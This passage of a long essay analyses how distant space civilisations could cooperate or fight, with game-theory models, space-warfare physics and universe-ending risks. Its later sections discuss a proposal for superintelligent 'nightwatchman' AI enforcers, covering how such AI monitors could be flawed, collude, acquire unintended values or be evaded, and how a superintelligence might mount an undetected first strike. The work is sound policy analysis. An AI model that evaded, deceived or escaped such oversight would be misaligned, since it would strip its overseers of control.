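| Joint court | Settle disputes about borders and bargains | Finding judges whom neither side controls |
| Shared monitoring | Place observers from several zones inside each one | The host can hide things or expel the observers |
| Cross-zone associations | Connect scientists, families, religions or trades across borders | Zones may restrict contact to protect their values |

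The court would be hardest to staff with only two zones, because no third zone could supply a judge. The judges would have to come from associations that span both zones, or be artificial. Even neutral judges can have trouble with complicated disputes. Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher whom Aligica and Tarko discuss, warned that a ruling can have unforeseen effects on people the court never heard. He thought that the more parties a dispute affects, the stronger the case for leaving it to politics or the market. A ruling on who may use a star might change the bargaining position of every zone nearby, so the court would need to hear from those zones too.

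Shared monitoring would also help with bargains that a distant observer can't check. Observers inside Andy's zone might be able to tell whether his computers were running copies of Earl. They would need access to the machines and a reporting channel that Andy couldn't block, and he would have to accept both before the bargain began.

The delays that would hamper other shared rules between galaxies would also hamper these bodies. Local branches could act without waiting for each other, but they might come to interpret the common rules differently.

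### Why a powerful zone would comply

A powerful zone might obey a joint court to keep the benefits it gets from other bodies. Suppose it belongs to a court, a monitoring service and a scientific association, each worth 2 a round. Suspension from any of them starts the next round and is permanent. With a discount factor of 0.9, the benefits lost through one suspension have a present value of 18. The zone could make a one-time gain of 25 by refusing to pay damages the court has awarded, and of 5 by cheating in each of the other two bodies.

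| Arrangement | Total gain from cheating | Later loss, valued today | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court acts alone | 25 | 18 | No |
| Either other body acts alone | 5 | 18 | Yes |
| All three suspend a cheat together | 35 | 54 | Yes |

The last row counts all the gains because a zone that expects to lose everything may as well cheat everywhere at once. Joint suspension works here because the other two bodies can withhold more than they need to protect their own rules. If cheating brought 25 in every body, the zone would gain 75 and lose 54, so joint suspension wouldn't deter it. Joint suspension also fails when contact is rare. If each round came once a century and the zone discounted the future at 1% a year, it would lose only about 3.5 from being suspended by all three bodies.

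Joint suspension also reduces the independence that made having several bodies useful. If the court, the monitors and the scientists always act together, one mistaken verdict cuts a zone off from all three, and whoever captures the court gains influence over the other two. Letting each body review the evidence before it joins a suspension could limit this danger, but a body might then refuse whenever the offender is its most valuable member.

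Pressure could also come from inside the powerful zone. Scientists who would lose contact with colleagues in other zones, or families with relatives across the border, might press their leaders to comply. Vincent Ostrom conjectured that polycentric order in one part of social life creates pressure for it in others, and that central control likewise creates pressure for more central control. If he was right, cross-zone associations would fit easily into a zone with independent courts and many centres of power, but a tightly unified zone would try to bring them under control. A zone run by a single artificial mind might contain nobody who could object.

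Associations would therefore restrain some zones much less than others, and the zones they restrained least could be the most dangerous neighbours. Zones might respond by making trade and shared research conditional on open associations and resident observers from the start. A zone that expected to need its neighbours for a long time could accept those terms without giving up much, while a zone that expected to conquer them would have much less reason to accept.

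## When one zone could conquer another: power, patience and defence

Retaliation, fines and boycotts come after a breach, so somebody has to survive to impose them, and conquest may leave nobody who can. A zone that conquers its only neighbour has no one left to fear and can stop paying for weapons. Patience helps two zones cooperate when each can punish the other later, but when conquest is possible it can favour war, because a patient zone puts more weight on the lasting benefits of victory.

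### How patience can favour war

In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) model conflict over time and find that parties that care more about the future waste more of their resources. The waste also rises with the parties' initial resources, how fast those resources can grow and how effective fighting is. All of these could be high for value zones. In *Conflict without Misperception or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) found that patience can make open war more likely even in a model with a fixed end.

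McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, give a simpler model. Suppose two zones share a pie worth 1 in each round. They can't make a binding agreement to disarm, so each spends *a* per round on arms. Either can start a war, which each has an even chance of winning. The war destroys a share *b* of that round's pie. The winner takes the rest, and then has the whole pie in every later round without needing arms. The loser gets nothing. With *d* as the discount factor, as before, peace is worth

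(½ − *a*)/(1 − *d*)

to each zone, and war is worth

½(1 − *b*) − *a* + ½*d*/(1 − *d*).

War is the better choice if

*d*/(1 − *d*) > *b*/(2*a*).

A zone that goes to war trades a certain half of the pie for an even chance of all of it, which is worth the same on average. But war destroys part of the pie only once, while peace requires both zones to spend on arms every round. If each zone spends 0.1 of the pie on arms per round and war destroys half of one round's pie, war is the better choice when the discount factor is above about 0.71. A more destructive war or lower arms spending raises that threshold.

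| Arms per zone, each round | Destruction, in rounds of pie | War pays if the discount factor is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.996 |

Above the threshold, the zones can't prevent war by dividing the pie differently. Their combined expected payoff is higher from war than from an armed peace, so under any division at least one of them would rather fight.

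Patience also affects how much the zones spend on arms. When McBride and Skaperdas let each side choose its own arms spending, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubled that spending. It did so because the prize for winning a war that destroys half a round's pie grew from 9.5 rounds of pie to 19.5. Higher spending makes peace more expensive to keep.

The zones could instead agree to disarm and threaten to punish any breach. But if a zone attacks and wins, nobody is left to punish it. In an earlier version of the article, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) add that even where such threats could keep the peace, war is likely to remain an equilibrium for some discount factors (the weight parties give to the future). So patience is not a general reason to expect peace between parties that can eliminate each other.

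This is a problem for distant zones, which need enormous patience for reciprocity to work at all. Suppose two zones were just patient enough for reciprocity to work between the Milky Way and Andromeda (a discount rate of about 2.8 in ten million per year). Suppose also that each spent 2.5% of its income on arms, roughly the average that McBride and Skaperdas report for countries in 2007. A war between them would be worth fighting if it destroyed less than about 90,000 years of their joint income. That limit is lower after allowing for the time the war would take, but even a very destructive war could still be worth fighting.

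### Contented zones and lasting damage

The calculation assumes that a zone values its last star as much as its first, but for many values each extra star matters less. Suppose a zone's satisfaction is the square root of what it has. In the example with arms at 0.1, peace leaves it with 0.4 in each round, which gives a satisfaction of 0.63. After a war its satisfaction would be 1 if it won and 0 if it lost, or 0.5 on average, so it prefers peace however patient it is. The square root is an exponent of 0.5, and any exponent below about 0.76 gives the same result.

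Nardo's local side has even less reason to gamble. Distant resources are worth almost nothing to it, so an even chance of winning everything is worth only about half of what it already has. Expansive values are more worrying because zones that hold them may always want more resources. A zone that wants to maximise total wellbeing could have a stronger motive for conquest than one whose people mostly want leisure and children. Zones that find their neighbours' conduct intolerable are also a problem, because peace is worth less to them.

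Enough patience can outweigh any one-time loss, but not a loss that recurs in every round. War is therefore never worthwhile if it permanently destroys a share of the pie equal to 2*a* (20% in the example) or more. Zones could never recover the stars they burned to fight, so a long war could easily do this much damage.

Cutting arms from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the threshold from 0.71 to 0.96, and permanent damage of only 2% is then enough to deter war. But lightly armed zones may be easier to conquer by surprise, so the cuts would be safe only if the zones could inspect each other or defend themselves using few resources.

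Unequal strength needn't cause war either, provided the zones divide the pie accordingly. Suppose one zone has an 80% chance of winning and the other 20%, with arms at 0.1, destruction at 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.7. The stronger zone would reject an equal division and attack. It would accept a share of at least 75%, and the weaker zone would accept at least 24%, so they could still make peace, with only 1% to spare. An equal division chosen because it seemed fair would probably not last. Even an unequal agreement could fail if the zones' relative strength later changed.

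### Students who chose to fight

McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Two students at a time competed for 100 points per round, and each paid 30 for arms, which the instructions called a "standard fee". Each then chose to "split" or "flip". If both split, each kept 20 points in every round. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random and destroyed 30 points. The winner got 40 in that round and the loser lost 30. In any later round, the winner got 100 and the loser got nothing.

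Each pair chose only once, and that choice applied for the whole game. The chance of another round, which served as the discount factor, was 0, 0.5 or 0.75. According to the formula, war should be worthwhile when that chance is above one third.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from peace | Expected points from war | Choices for war | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
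| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The students fought more when the future mattered more, as the model predicts. But the share choosing war barely rose between the last two rows, although the average gain from fighting rose from 15 points to 75. Some students may have disliked the risk. The first row is also worrying, because fighting there made both sides worse off on average, yet about half the pairs still ended up at war, since one student choosing to fight was enough to start one.

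After the experiment, 52 of the students could explain why a longer future favours conflict. About two-thirds of them had followed the predicted pattern, compared with a fifth of the others. This is fairly good evidence that people respond to the incentive when they understand it. It is weaker evidence of how often zones would fight, because arms took up 60% of each student's share of the prize and the students could not negotiate a different division.

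McBride and Skaperdas also point to the Second World War. When Japan was seeking a settlement, the Allies kept fighting, partly to prevent the kind of recovery Germany had made after 1918. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that people may fight harder in ethnic and religious wars because they identify with the distant future of their group. The same could be true of zones founded on shared values. But the Allies had other motives too, and victory did not let them disarm, because they were soon arming against each other.

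### When two zones might combine against a third

A third zone makes conquest less rewarding, because the winner still has to arm against the third. It also makes new alliances possible, which political scientists have studied as the balance of power. In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) assumed that national leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, they later modelled states that have nobody to enforce their agreements and that hold a divisible resource, which also determines who wins a war. They concluded that anarchy can be stable in at least one abstract world.

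An example with similar assumptions shows how this could happen. Suppose zones A, B and C hold 40, 35 and 25 units of resources, the side with more always wins, and fighting destroys nothing. Any two zones can defeat the third. A and B might want to divide C, but if either ends up with more than half of the total, it can conquer the other. They would have to split C's resources so that each held exactly 50, and trust each other to keep to that split during the war.

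C can make A a better offer by giving it 10 units, which brings A to 50 without fighting. A can gain nothing more by joining an attack, because no partner would let it hold more than half. B and C hold the other 50, so they can resist A as long as they stay together. All three zones survive, but C is left with fewer units.

This peace is fragile because it requires everyone to know exactly how strong everyone else is, and C to be able to hand over resources quickly. A little extra growth would take A past half and let it conquer both of the others. In a later book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose added growth, preventive war, the costs of fighting and geography to the theory. They distinguished a system in which no state risks losing its sovereignty from one in which shares of wealth and power also change only through economic growth. In the example, C keeps its sovereignty but can't count on keeping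 its resources.

A modest advantage for defenders can make C less safe. Suppose the zones again hold 40, 35 and 25, but an attacker now needs more than twice the defender's strength. A and B can still conquer C together, because they hold three times as much. But B no longer has to fear A afterwards. Even if A took everything C had, it would hold 65 to B's 35, which is less than twice as much. B therefore loses one of its main reasons to protect C. C is safe from A and B together only if attackers need more than three times the defender's strength.

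Weak zones might also join a conqueror to share in the gains or avoid being next, which scholars call bandwagoning. *Bandwagoning for Profit* describes two views of how states respond to a rising power. People who expect bandwagoning think small local disruptions can quickly spread through the whole system. Those who expect states to balance against the strongest think local systems correct themselves, so a prudent power can stay out of distant quarrels. Zones would need to know which pattern to expect before ignoring a distant conquest.

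### Lasers, projectiles and invasion fleets

All these models take the resources lost to fighting as given. Between galaxies, physics may make those losses very high. In *War in space*, a 2026 talk for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge argues that there would be defence dominance, a state of technology in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. He imagines two neighbouring galaxies whose inhabitants use the energy of every star and have invented everything that known physics allows.

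The attackers' fastest weapon would be a laser. If they could combine the output of huge numbers of stars, they might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a single target. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, which the beam would deliver in about a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin says microseconds, which doesn't follow from these figures.) The target would get no warning, because no signal can travel faster than light.

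But the attackers would have to aim using light that left their targets 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could still hit stars, planets and anything built around them, but they would struggle to hit a space habitat that changed course at random. Defenders could take hydrogen out of their stars and use it to fuel billions of moving habitats, leaving few large targets.

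Relativistic projectiles, objects travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, could correct their aim on the way, but they would be slower than light, so the defenders might see them coming. Using a laser to blind a projectile or push it slightly off course would probably be enough to make it miss everything. The attackers would have to use enough energy to accelerate each projectile, while the defenders would need only enough to deflect it.

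The table shows how much these obstacles depend on distance. It assumes that a habitat changes its speed by one metre per second, about the pace of a slow walk, just after the attacker sees it, and that a projectile travels at 90% of the speed of light.

| Distance | Age of the information when a laser hits | How far the habitat has strayed | Longest warning of a projectile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun to Neptune | 8 hours | 29 km | 27 minutes |
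| 10 light years | 20 years | 630,000 km | 1.1 years |
| Milky Way to Andromeda | 5 million years | 160 billion km | about 280,000 years |

An invasion fleet would have to slow down as it arrived. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's point that the ships must carry the fuel for this, because nobody at the destination will help them stop. If each tonne of ship needs nine tonnes of fuel to brake, the attackers must accelerate ten tonnes for every tonne that arrives. The braking would also be visible for thousands of years, and the fleet would face an enemy with all its industry close by.

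Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and that most galaxies will have little reason to fight. Even an AI system that only wanted paperclips would get more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading another. The exceptions are young or careless civilisations, which might still cluster around their stars, and attackers who value an enemy's destruction for its own sake. Wiblin adds that other civilisations would see such a campaign and might intervene.

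### How far the physics supports this

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review of Millidge's essay, lists nine objections but still calls the conclusion probably right. Its main objection is that the laser beam, sent from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide, would spread far too much over 2.5 million light years to destroy anything. The review puts the required width at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, but its own formula gives about 10¹¹ metres for near-infrared light and a spot 300 kilometres in radius. A mirror that wide would span roughly two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which is perhaps within reach of people who could build telescope arrays light years across.

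The review also argues that deflecting a projectile takes substantial energy. It estimates that pushing a million-tonne projectile off course at 25 metres per second would take about 10²⁰ joules. But at 90% of the speed of light, the projectile carries about a million times as much energy, so the defenders still have a huge advantage if they find it in time.

Some of the other objections favour the attackers more. An invasion fleet might brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail, which pushes against the thin gas between the stars, though the sail would glow. Dispersed habitats would give off as much heat as concentrated ones, so they couldn't easily hide. But they don't all have to hide, as long as each one is hard to hit and none is essential.

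The most important objection for value zones is that Millidge assumes two equal sides. If attacking takes ten times the resources of defending, a zone with twenty times its neighbour's resources still has enough to attack. The defenders' advantage also shrinks as the two sides get closer. A laser fired from ten light years away could threaten a habitat that had strayed from its course by less than twice the distance from the Earth to the Moon, especially if the attacker spread its fire over the area. Inside the solar system, defenders would have minutes to respond, and most of what people own there would be on planets or in predictable orbits. The first zones would probably be close together and lack dispersed habitats, so defenders might gain the advantage only after the period when the zones needed it most.

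It could also make that period more dangerous. If the first settlers of a galaxy can hold it for good, each group has more to gain by getting there first, which strengthens the motive for the race that Forethought describes.

### Surprise attacks

Security experts often speak of a defender's dilemma, in which the defender has to stop every attack because one success is enough for the attacker. Some writers on AI security reply that defenders can create an attacker's dilemma, because an attacker usually has to complete many steps unnoticed and the defender may need to notice only one. If each of 20 steps carries an independent 10% risk of discovery, the plot has about an 88% chance of being discovered. Large attacks also tend to involve more people, any of whom could reveal them. On this view, order doesn't need a ruler as long as would-be attackers expect to be discovered and the consequences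 to outweigh the gains.

Critics answer that superintelligence could undermine each part of this argument. It could invent a weapon that nobody knew to look for, build it underground or far out in space, and expand its hidden factories very quickly. It might not need human helpers, who could expose the plan. Above all, the argument depends on somebody surviving the attack and being able to punish the attacker, which a good enough first strike could prevent.

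In the model of two zones, suppose whichever zone strikes first has an 80% chance of winning, with arms at 0.1 and destruction at 0.5. Under an equal division, a zone gains by striking first whenever the discount factor is above 0.2. Giving one zone a larger share doesn't solve the problem, because each has an 80% chance if it moves first, and they can't both get more than half. Each also knows that the other has the same reason to strike.

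Forces that can retaliate after a surprise attack would help, and Wiblin includes them among the defences a galaxy should build. In this example, retaliation would have to destroy half of the pie permanently to deter a zone, however patient it is. A zone might manage that by hiding weapons where its neighbour couldn't find them. But hidden weapons make inspection harder, and a neighbour can't tell from outside whether they are for retaliation or a first strike.

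The critics' objection is more serious if the zones develop unevenly. A zone with an early lead in superintelligence might be able to disarm its neighbours before they understood what was happening. If all the zones had systems of similar ability, each could use them to search for new weapons and prepare defences. They might still miss something, but an attacker would also have to worry about what the defenders had invented in secret.

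### What strong defences protect

If defenders do have the advantage, it protects every zone, including those that break the rules. A zone that takes an unclaimed star in breach of an agreement has the defender's advantage once it has settled there. A zone full of suffering can keep out an army sent to end the suffering just as well as one sent to steal its territory. The other zones would then have to rely on exclusion, which a self-sufficient zone can ignore.

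Suppose there are five equal zones, and consider how many times its own strength a defender can resist.

| Strength a defender can resist | What the other zones can do by force |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times its own | Any three can conquer a fourth |
| 3.5 times its own | All four can conquer the fifth, but three can't |
| 4.5 times its own | Even all four together can't |

The middle row looks best, because the other zones could stop a serious offence, but only if they all agreed. But the range is narrow, and the zones could easily miss it, since their position would depend largely on distance and technology. Four zones could also unite to rob the fifth. If the zones are unequal, there may be no such range, because a level of defence that protects the weakest zone from its neighbours could make the strongest one impossible to punish.

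Wiblin suggests that negotiation or trade might take fewer resources than war when one civilisation wants another to stop doing something. That seems right, and they may be the only options against a well-defended offender. But compensating an offender for stopping an atrocity also rewards anyone who can credibly threaten to begin one.

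## Harms that cannot be punished afterwards, and the case for an enforcer in every zone

Reciprocity, boycotts and fines work only if someone survives a breach to respond to it and the offender still has something to lose. If a technology destroyed every zone, nobody would be left to respond, and a self-sufficient, well-defended zone that filled itself with suffering might have nothing to lose. Forethought proposes to prevent such acts by putting an artificial enforcer in every settled star system. This could work where distant punishment fails, but the enforcers would closely resemble a sovereign and would have to be extraordinarily reliable.

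### Destruction that spreads

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) listed disasters that could start in one star system and destroy a civilisation spread across a galaxy. The table gives Stone's guesses for three of them.

| Danger | How it would spread | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
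| Self-replicating machines | Armed probes copy themselves and attack settlements | 100% | 75% |
| Strange matter | A hypothetical, more stable kind of matter converts ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | Space collapses into a lower-energy state, starting from one point | 50% | 100% |

Self-replicating machines are the least speculative of these dangers and probably the easiest to fight. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the post, argued that an advanced civilisation could watch for them and destroy them before they became strong enough to win. Stone's follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, accepts that defence might be easy unless somebody released the machines into uninhabited space, where they could grow stronger first. Nobody knows whether strange matter exists, though it might form when neutron stars collide. Stone thinks a very advanced civilisation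 could probably repel it.

Vacuum decay would be worse, because nobody could stop it or get any useful warning. It can happen only if empty space is a false vacuum, a state that survives small disturbances but does not have the lowest possible energy. Damon Binder, in *Destroying the universe*, compares it to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. A very small bubble dissolves because making its surface takes more energy than its volume releases, but a bubble above a critical size keeps growing. In vacuum decay, the wall of the growing bubble would accelerate to nearly the speed of light.

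Binder puts the chance that we live in a false vacuum at around 90%, but the chance that even a galactic civilisation could deliberately trigger its decay at only about 25%. The best-understood method would take less than a kilojoule of energy, but it requires a great many Higgs bosons (heavy, short-lived particles) in one precise state. There seems to be no reliable way to produce that state. Present-day accelerators pose no danger, since cosmic rays have struck the Earth with far more energy throughout its history.

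Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, approached 105 researchers and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6% chance that we live in a false vacuum. If we do, they gave an average chance of 18.8% that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger its decay. But few of them held a view near that average. Eleven answered 0%, some because they thought the hot early universe would already have set off any decay that technology could. Five answered 90% or more, because they expected such technology to achieve anything that physics allows. (With two further answers of 10% and 50%, these imply an average of at least 25%, so the published figure may be wrong.)

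Finnveden gave a good reason to doubt that technology could achieve everything physics allows. Physicists can predict how a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms would behave, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

The threat of punishment would add little protection against vacuum decay. Anyone who triggered it would die too, so a zone that wants to survive already has an overwhelming reason not to trigger it deliberately. The danger comes from zones that want everything to end and from zones that are careless. Suppose one of five equal zones considers an experiment that could destroy them all. If it alone would benefit, and it counts only its own losses, it will accept a risk five times as high as the five zones would accept if they decided together.

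The other zones could still punish the preparations. Binder suggests that making even one suitable Higgs boson with a particle beam might require an accelerator 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Neighbours might notice its construction in time to object, but zones in another galaxy would learn of it millions of years too late.

### Suffering that outsiders cannot reach

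Avi Parrack, another commenter on Stone's post, once opposed strong space governance for fear of tyranny but came to think it might be necessary. One reason was that strong defences would also keep out anyone who wanted to rescue a cruel zone's victims. Parrack thinks zones could safely do without governance only if good values tended to win by themselves, and doubts that they do.

The two kinds of harm may also be connected. Stone thinks the most likely motive for starting a galaxy-wide disaster would be to end suffering on an enormous scale. A zone that tortured its inhabitants could therefore endanger every other zone, even if it never acted outside its own borders.

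### How small risks add up

Suppose each of *n* zones has an independent chance *p* of starting a spreading disaster in each period. The chance that no zone does so in *t* periods is

(1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

If *p* is one in a million per century, the chance of safety is as follows.

| Number of zones | After a century | After 10,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9995% | 99.95% | 95% |
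| 1,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 million | 37% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Five zones would have a 50% chance of lasting about 14 million years, while a million zones would have the same chance of lasting about 70 years. Keeping the number of zones small would therefore probably let them last much longer, but it would not make them permanently safe.

Having very few zones can also be dangerous, because a local disaster might then kill everyone. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Stone's post, gave an example in which each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the others as well. Survivors can resettle the planets that fail. The chance that everyone dies in a given century is about 10% with one planet and 1% with two. The risk is lowest with about six planets, at roughly seven in a million, and rises to about 63% with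 a million planets. Ord calls the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary, but it suggests that a handful of zones could be safer than one or a great many.

The calculation should count independently governed places. Ord argues that doubling a star system's population need not double its risk, because a well-governed system isn't as weak as its most irresponsible citizen. But a zone that spans a galaxy can't quickly supervise its distant settlements. Five such zones could contain millions of places where somebody might make a fatal mistake, and the risk would be closer to that in the bottom row of the table.

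The assumption of independence is wrong for vacuum decay, because physics either allows someone to trigger it or does not. Forethought states this exception. If Binder's 25% estimate is right, there is a 75% chance that nobody could ever trigger it, however many zones try. Suffering and reckless expansion fit the assumption better, since each zone could go wrong separately.

The risk may also fall with time. If it started at one in a million per century for each zone and halved every century, five zones would have a 99.999% chance of staying safe forever, and a million zones would have about a 14% chance. Another commenter pointed out that a long record of safety would be some evidence that the risk is low. Stone replied that a civilisation needs to know whether its risk is zero or just tiny, and couldn't see how it would find out. The evidence is also weaker because only survivors can examine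 the record.

Some settlements might escape even if somebody triggered vacuum decay. In Binder's model of expansion across many galaxies, settlements at the frontier survive because a bubble that starts behind them can't catch up. The formula therefore gives the chance that no disaster starts, which is lower than the share of settlements that would survive.

Dividing the same resources among fewer zones doesn't reduce the expected harm from suffering confined to one zone if *p*, each zone's probability of turning cruel, stays the same. Five zones are less likely than a million to include a cruel one, but if one of the five turns cruel, a fifth of all resources may go to cruelty.

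### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought wants to prevent these harms because it thinks nobody could reliably punish them. Punishment would be delayed, and no particular galaxy would be responsible for punishing a distant offender. Each would prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the danger and expense of punishment to others. Forethought also argues that even an extremely low risk in each star system would still produce failures across billions of galaxies.

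The proposal, published in August 2026, would work roughly like this:

1. People delay expansion beyond the solar system until they have agreed on a short universal code. It would protect property and forbid destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering.
2. Every probe that leaves carries a nightwatchman, a superintelligent AI that enforces the code.
3. In the new settlement, the nightwatchman keeps enough power to defeat any challenger. It watches large industrial projects and makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.
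4. It stops any probe from leaving without a copy of itself, or in breach of rules against wasteful racing.
5. It audits computers and other resources to prevent forbidden activities, but otherwise lets the inhabitants govern themselves.
6. If people in different star systems want a binding contract, they can ask their nightwatchmen to enforce it. This could solve Earl's problem with Andy, since an enforcer near Andy could check what his computers were running.
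7. Legitimate authorities can send updates, such as a new prohibition that everyone has voted for or a warning about a newly discovered danger.

The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for shared projects. They could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted permanently out of contact, because a disaster in one could no longer reach the others. But nothing would then prevent suffering inside each galaxy.

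The accumulation argument also applies to the enforcers. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. With 100 billion star systems and a billion years, each nightwatchman's chance of failing would have to be far below one in 10¹⁸ per century. Nobody could establish such a figure by testing, so it would require a mathematical proof based on correct assumptions about the machine and its surroundings.

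### Drawbacks and objections

Forethought concedes that its plan could lock in a bad code. A broad code that is hard to change might prevent moral and social progress, while a very narrow or easily changed one would let dangerous groups get around it. It also concedes that surveillance would probably have to be extensive, which would make the future less valuable to some people. Forethought defends the plan as perhaps close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe, but would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

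Identical nightwatchmen could all share a flaw. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If every zone uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all the nightwatchmen fail. If 100 zones use 100 independent designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails. A single design is therefore safer against vacuum decay, where one failure would destroy everyone, but different designs are safer against tyranny or suffering, because a flaw would affect only one zone. Forethought recognises this trade-off, but no choice of design handles both dangers well.

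Readers had raised similar concerns about *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an earlier proposal for an AI peacekeeper on Earth. One asked, "who night-watches the night-watchman?" Another warned that a worldwide monopoly on violence is alarmingly close to worldwide authoritarianism. A third thought an AI trained as a watchman would probably acquire other values and could not be politically neutral.

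Even a perfectly obedient enforcer would have trouble applying vague rules. Commenters asked whether trespassing counts as violence, and whether a watchman should help an ethnic group secede from a state that is massacring it. The earlier proposal suggests that a panel of people or AI systems could interpret the rules, but zones would still have to agree on the panel. Zones might never agree on what counts as suffering, even if they quickly agreed that nobody may destroy the universe.

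Another objection is that an enforcer would change how states bargain. States now negotiate knowing they can go to war as a last resort. If an enforcer rules out war, the outcome depends heavily on what happens instead when talks fail, and a powerful state may reject the enforcer if it expects to do worse. Zones would probably have to decide who owns unclaimed stars before they installed any enforcers, so they would still face the hardest negotiation.

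One commenter doubted that searches for weapons would stay limited to weapons, because governments would be tempted to use the information for other purposes. Another suggested that an AI inspector could avoid this problem by deleting everything it learned except its report on the agreed topic. That seems to be an advantage over human inspectors, if the people being inspected can verify the deletion.

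### A sovereign in many copies

Within the limits of its code, each nightwatchman is a sovereign over its star system, because it can compel everyone there, including the government. The code binds people whether or not they find it worthwhile to follow, so it is not a self-enforcing institution. Calling the system polycentric would be misleading if every copy applied the same rules and had to reach the same decisions.

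No central government would give the copies daily orders, and zones could still organise trade, research and most other matters through reciprocity or joint courts. But whoever could update the code would have enormous power. If three of five zones could add prohibitions by majority vote, they could command the other two, whereas with a boycott they could only withhold trade. If every zone had a veto, a cruel zone could block a new rule against its own cruelty. If nobody could change the code, the founders would in effect rule forever.

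Distance also delays updates to the code, and some settlements would eventually be unable to receive them at all. Two galaxies 2.5 million light years apart could enforce different versions for 2.5 million years. Forethought expects few updates to be necessary because people will have learned most of the relevant physics before they leave. This seems more plausible for updates prompted by new weapons than for those prompted by new moral ideas.

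### Inspectors, alarms and several enforcers

Zones could instead exchange inspectors who report what they see but have no power to stop it. Inspectors could help only against dangerous projects that take longer than the report and the response combined. If two zones are ten light years apart, a report takes ten years to arrive, and a force travelling at 90% of the speed of light takes another eleven to respond, so the project would have to take more than about 21 years. Between the Milky Way and Andromeda, it would have to take more than five million years.

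Jacob Watts, another commenter on Stone's post, proposed automatic monitors that would look only for forbidden technology, alert others if they found any, and delete all other data. Stone liked the idea but worried that somebody could trigger vacuum decay before help arrived. Giving the monitors the power to shut down particular machines would avoid the delay. This would also make them local enforcers, but with much less power than a nightwatchman.

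Stone's follow-up considers capping the resources that any civilisation may own, in case some disasters take a huge amount of energy to start. Neighbours could enforce the cap together, which would also stop any one of them from dominating the rest. Stone expects this to fail among billions of civilisations, because a few would eventually reject the cap and combine their resources. The cap would be more realistic among five zones, whose members could watch each other individually. But a cap on energy would not prevent a disaster that takes little energy but great precision.

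Two zones that distrust a shared enforcer could each build their own and install it in the other's territory. The earlier night-watchman proposal includes a version of this, in which a Chinese system oversees the United States and its allies, and an American system oversees the rest of the world. The proposal leaves open what happens when the two systems disagree, for example over Taiwan. If one zone's enforcer abused its position, the other zone's enforcer could retaliate only after news had crossed the distance between them, so the limits on reciprocity would apply again.

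Each zone could also host three independently built enforcers. Suppose each has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes it both miss real violations and attack innocent people.

| Who must agree before force is used | Chance that flaws let a violation through | Chance that flaws permit a wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|
| A single enforcer | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
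| All three | 3% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of the three enforcers to agree reduces both dangers about thirtyfold, but only if their flaws are independent, which is doubtful if their builders use similar methods. The arrangement also requires that no enforcer be strong enough to defeat the other two, and that the three not collude.

### Who would make a zone accept an enforcer

An established zone could refuse to admit inspectors or expel them later. The other zones could treat either act as a breach, but they would have to respond with a boycott or an attack. A self-sufficient zone with strong defences could withstand both, and it is also the kind of zone that most needs inspecting.

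Forethought's proposal avoids this problem by installing the enforcer before a zone exists. Somebody must then stop every dangerous probe that tries to leave the solar system without an enforcer. Forethought sees no threat from probes that travel very slowly or carry no self-replicating technology, but doesn't know exactly where the danger begins. It warns that an enforcer sent later might be too slow or too weak to catch up. Stone is more hopeful about early missions, since faster ships could overtake them, but admits the settlers might be able to defend themselves.

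The launching powers could agree among themselves to require nightwatchmen. They would be close together and in frequent contact, so reciprocity and inspections would be much more likely to work than between galaxies. But the agreement would have to succeed every time. If 20 groups could launch a suitable probe, and each had an independent 1% chance of secretly doing so without a nightwatchman, there would be an 18% chance that at least one did. With 200 groups, the chance would be 87%.

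A single power that controlled all launches could enforce the requirement more easily. But it would already be a sovereign over everyone who wanted to leave, and the other groups would have to trust it not to write the code in its own favour.
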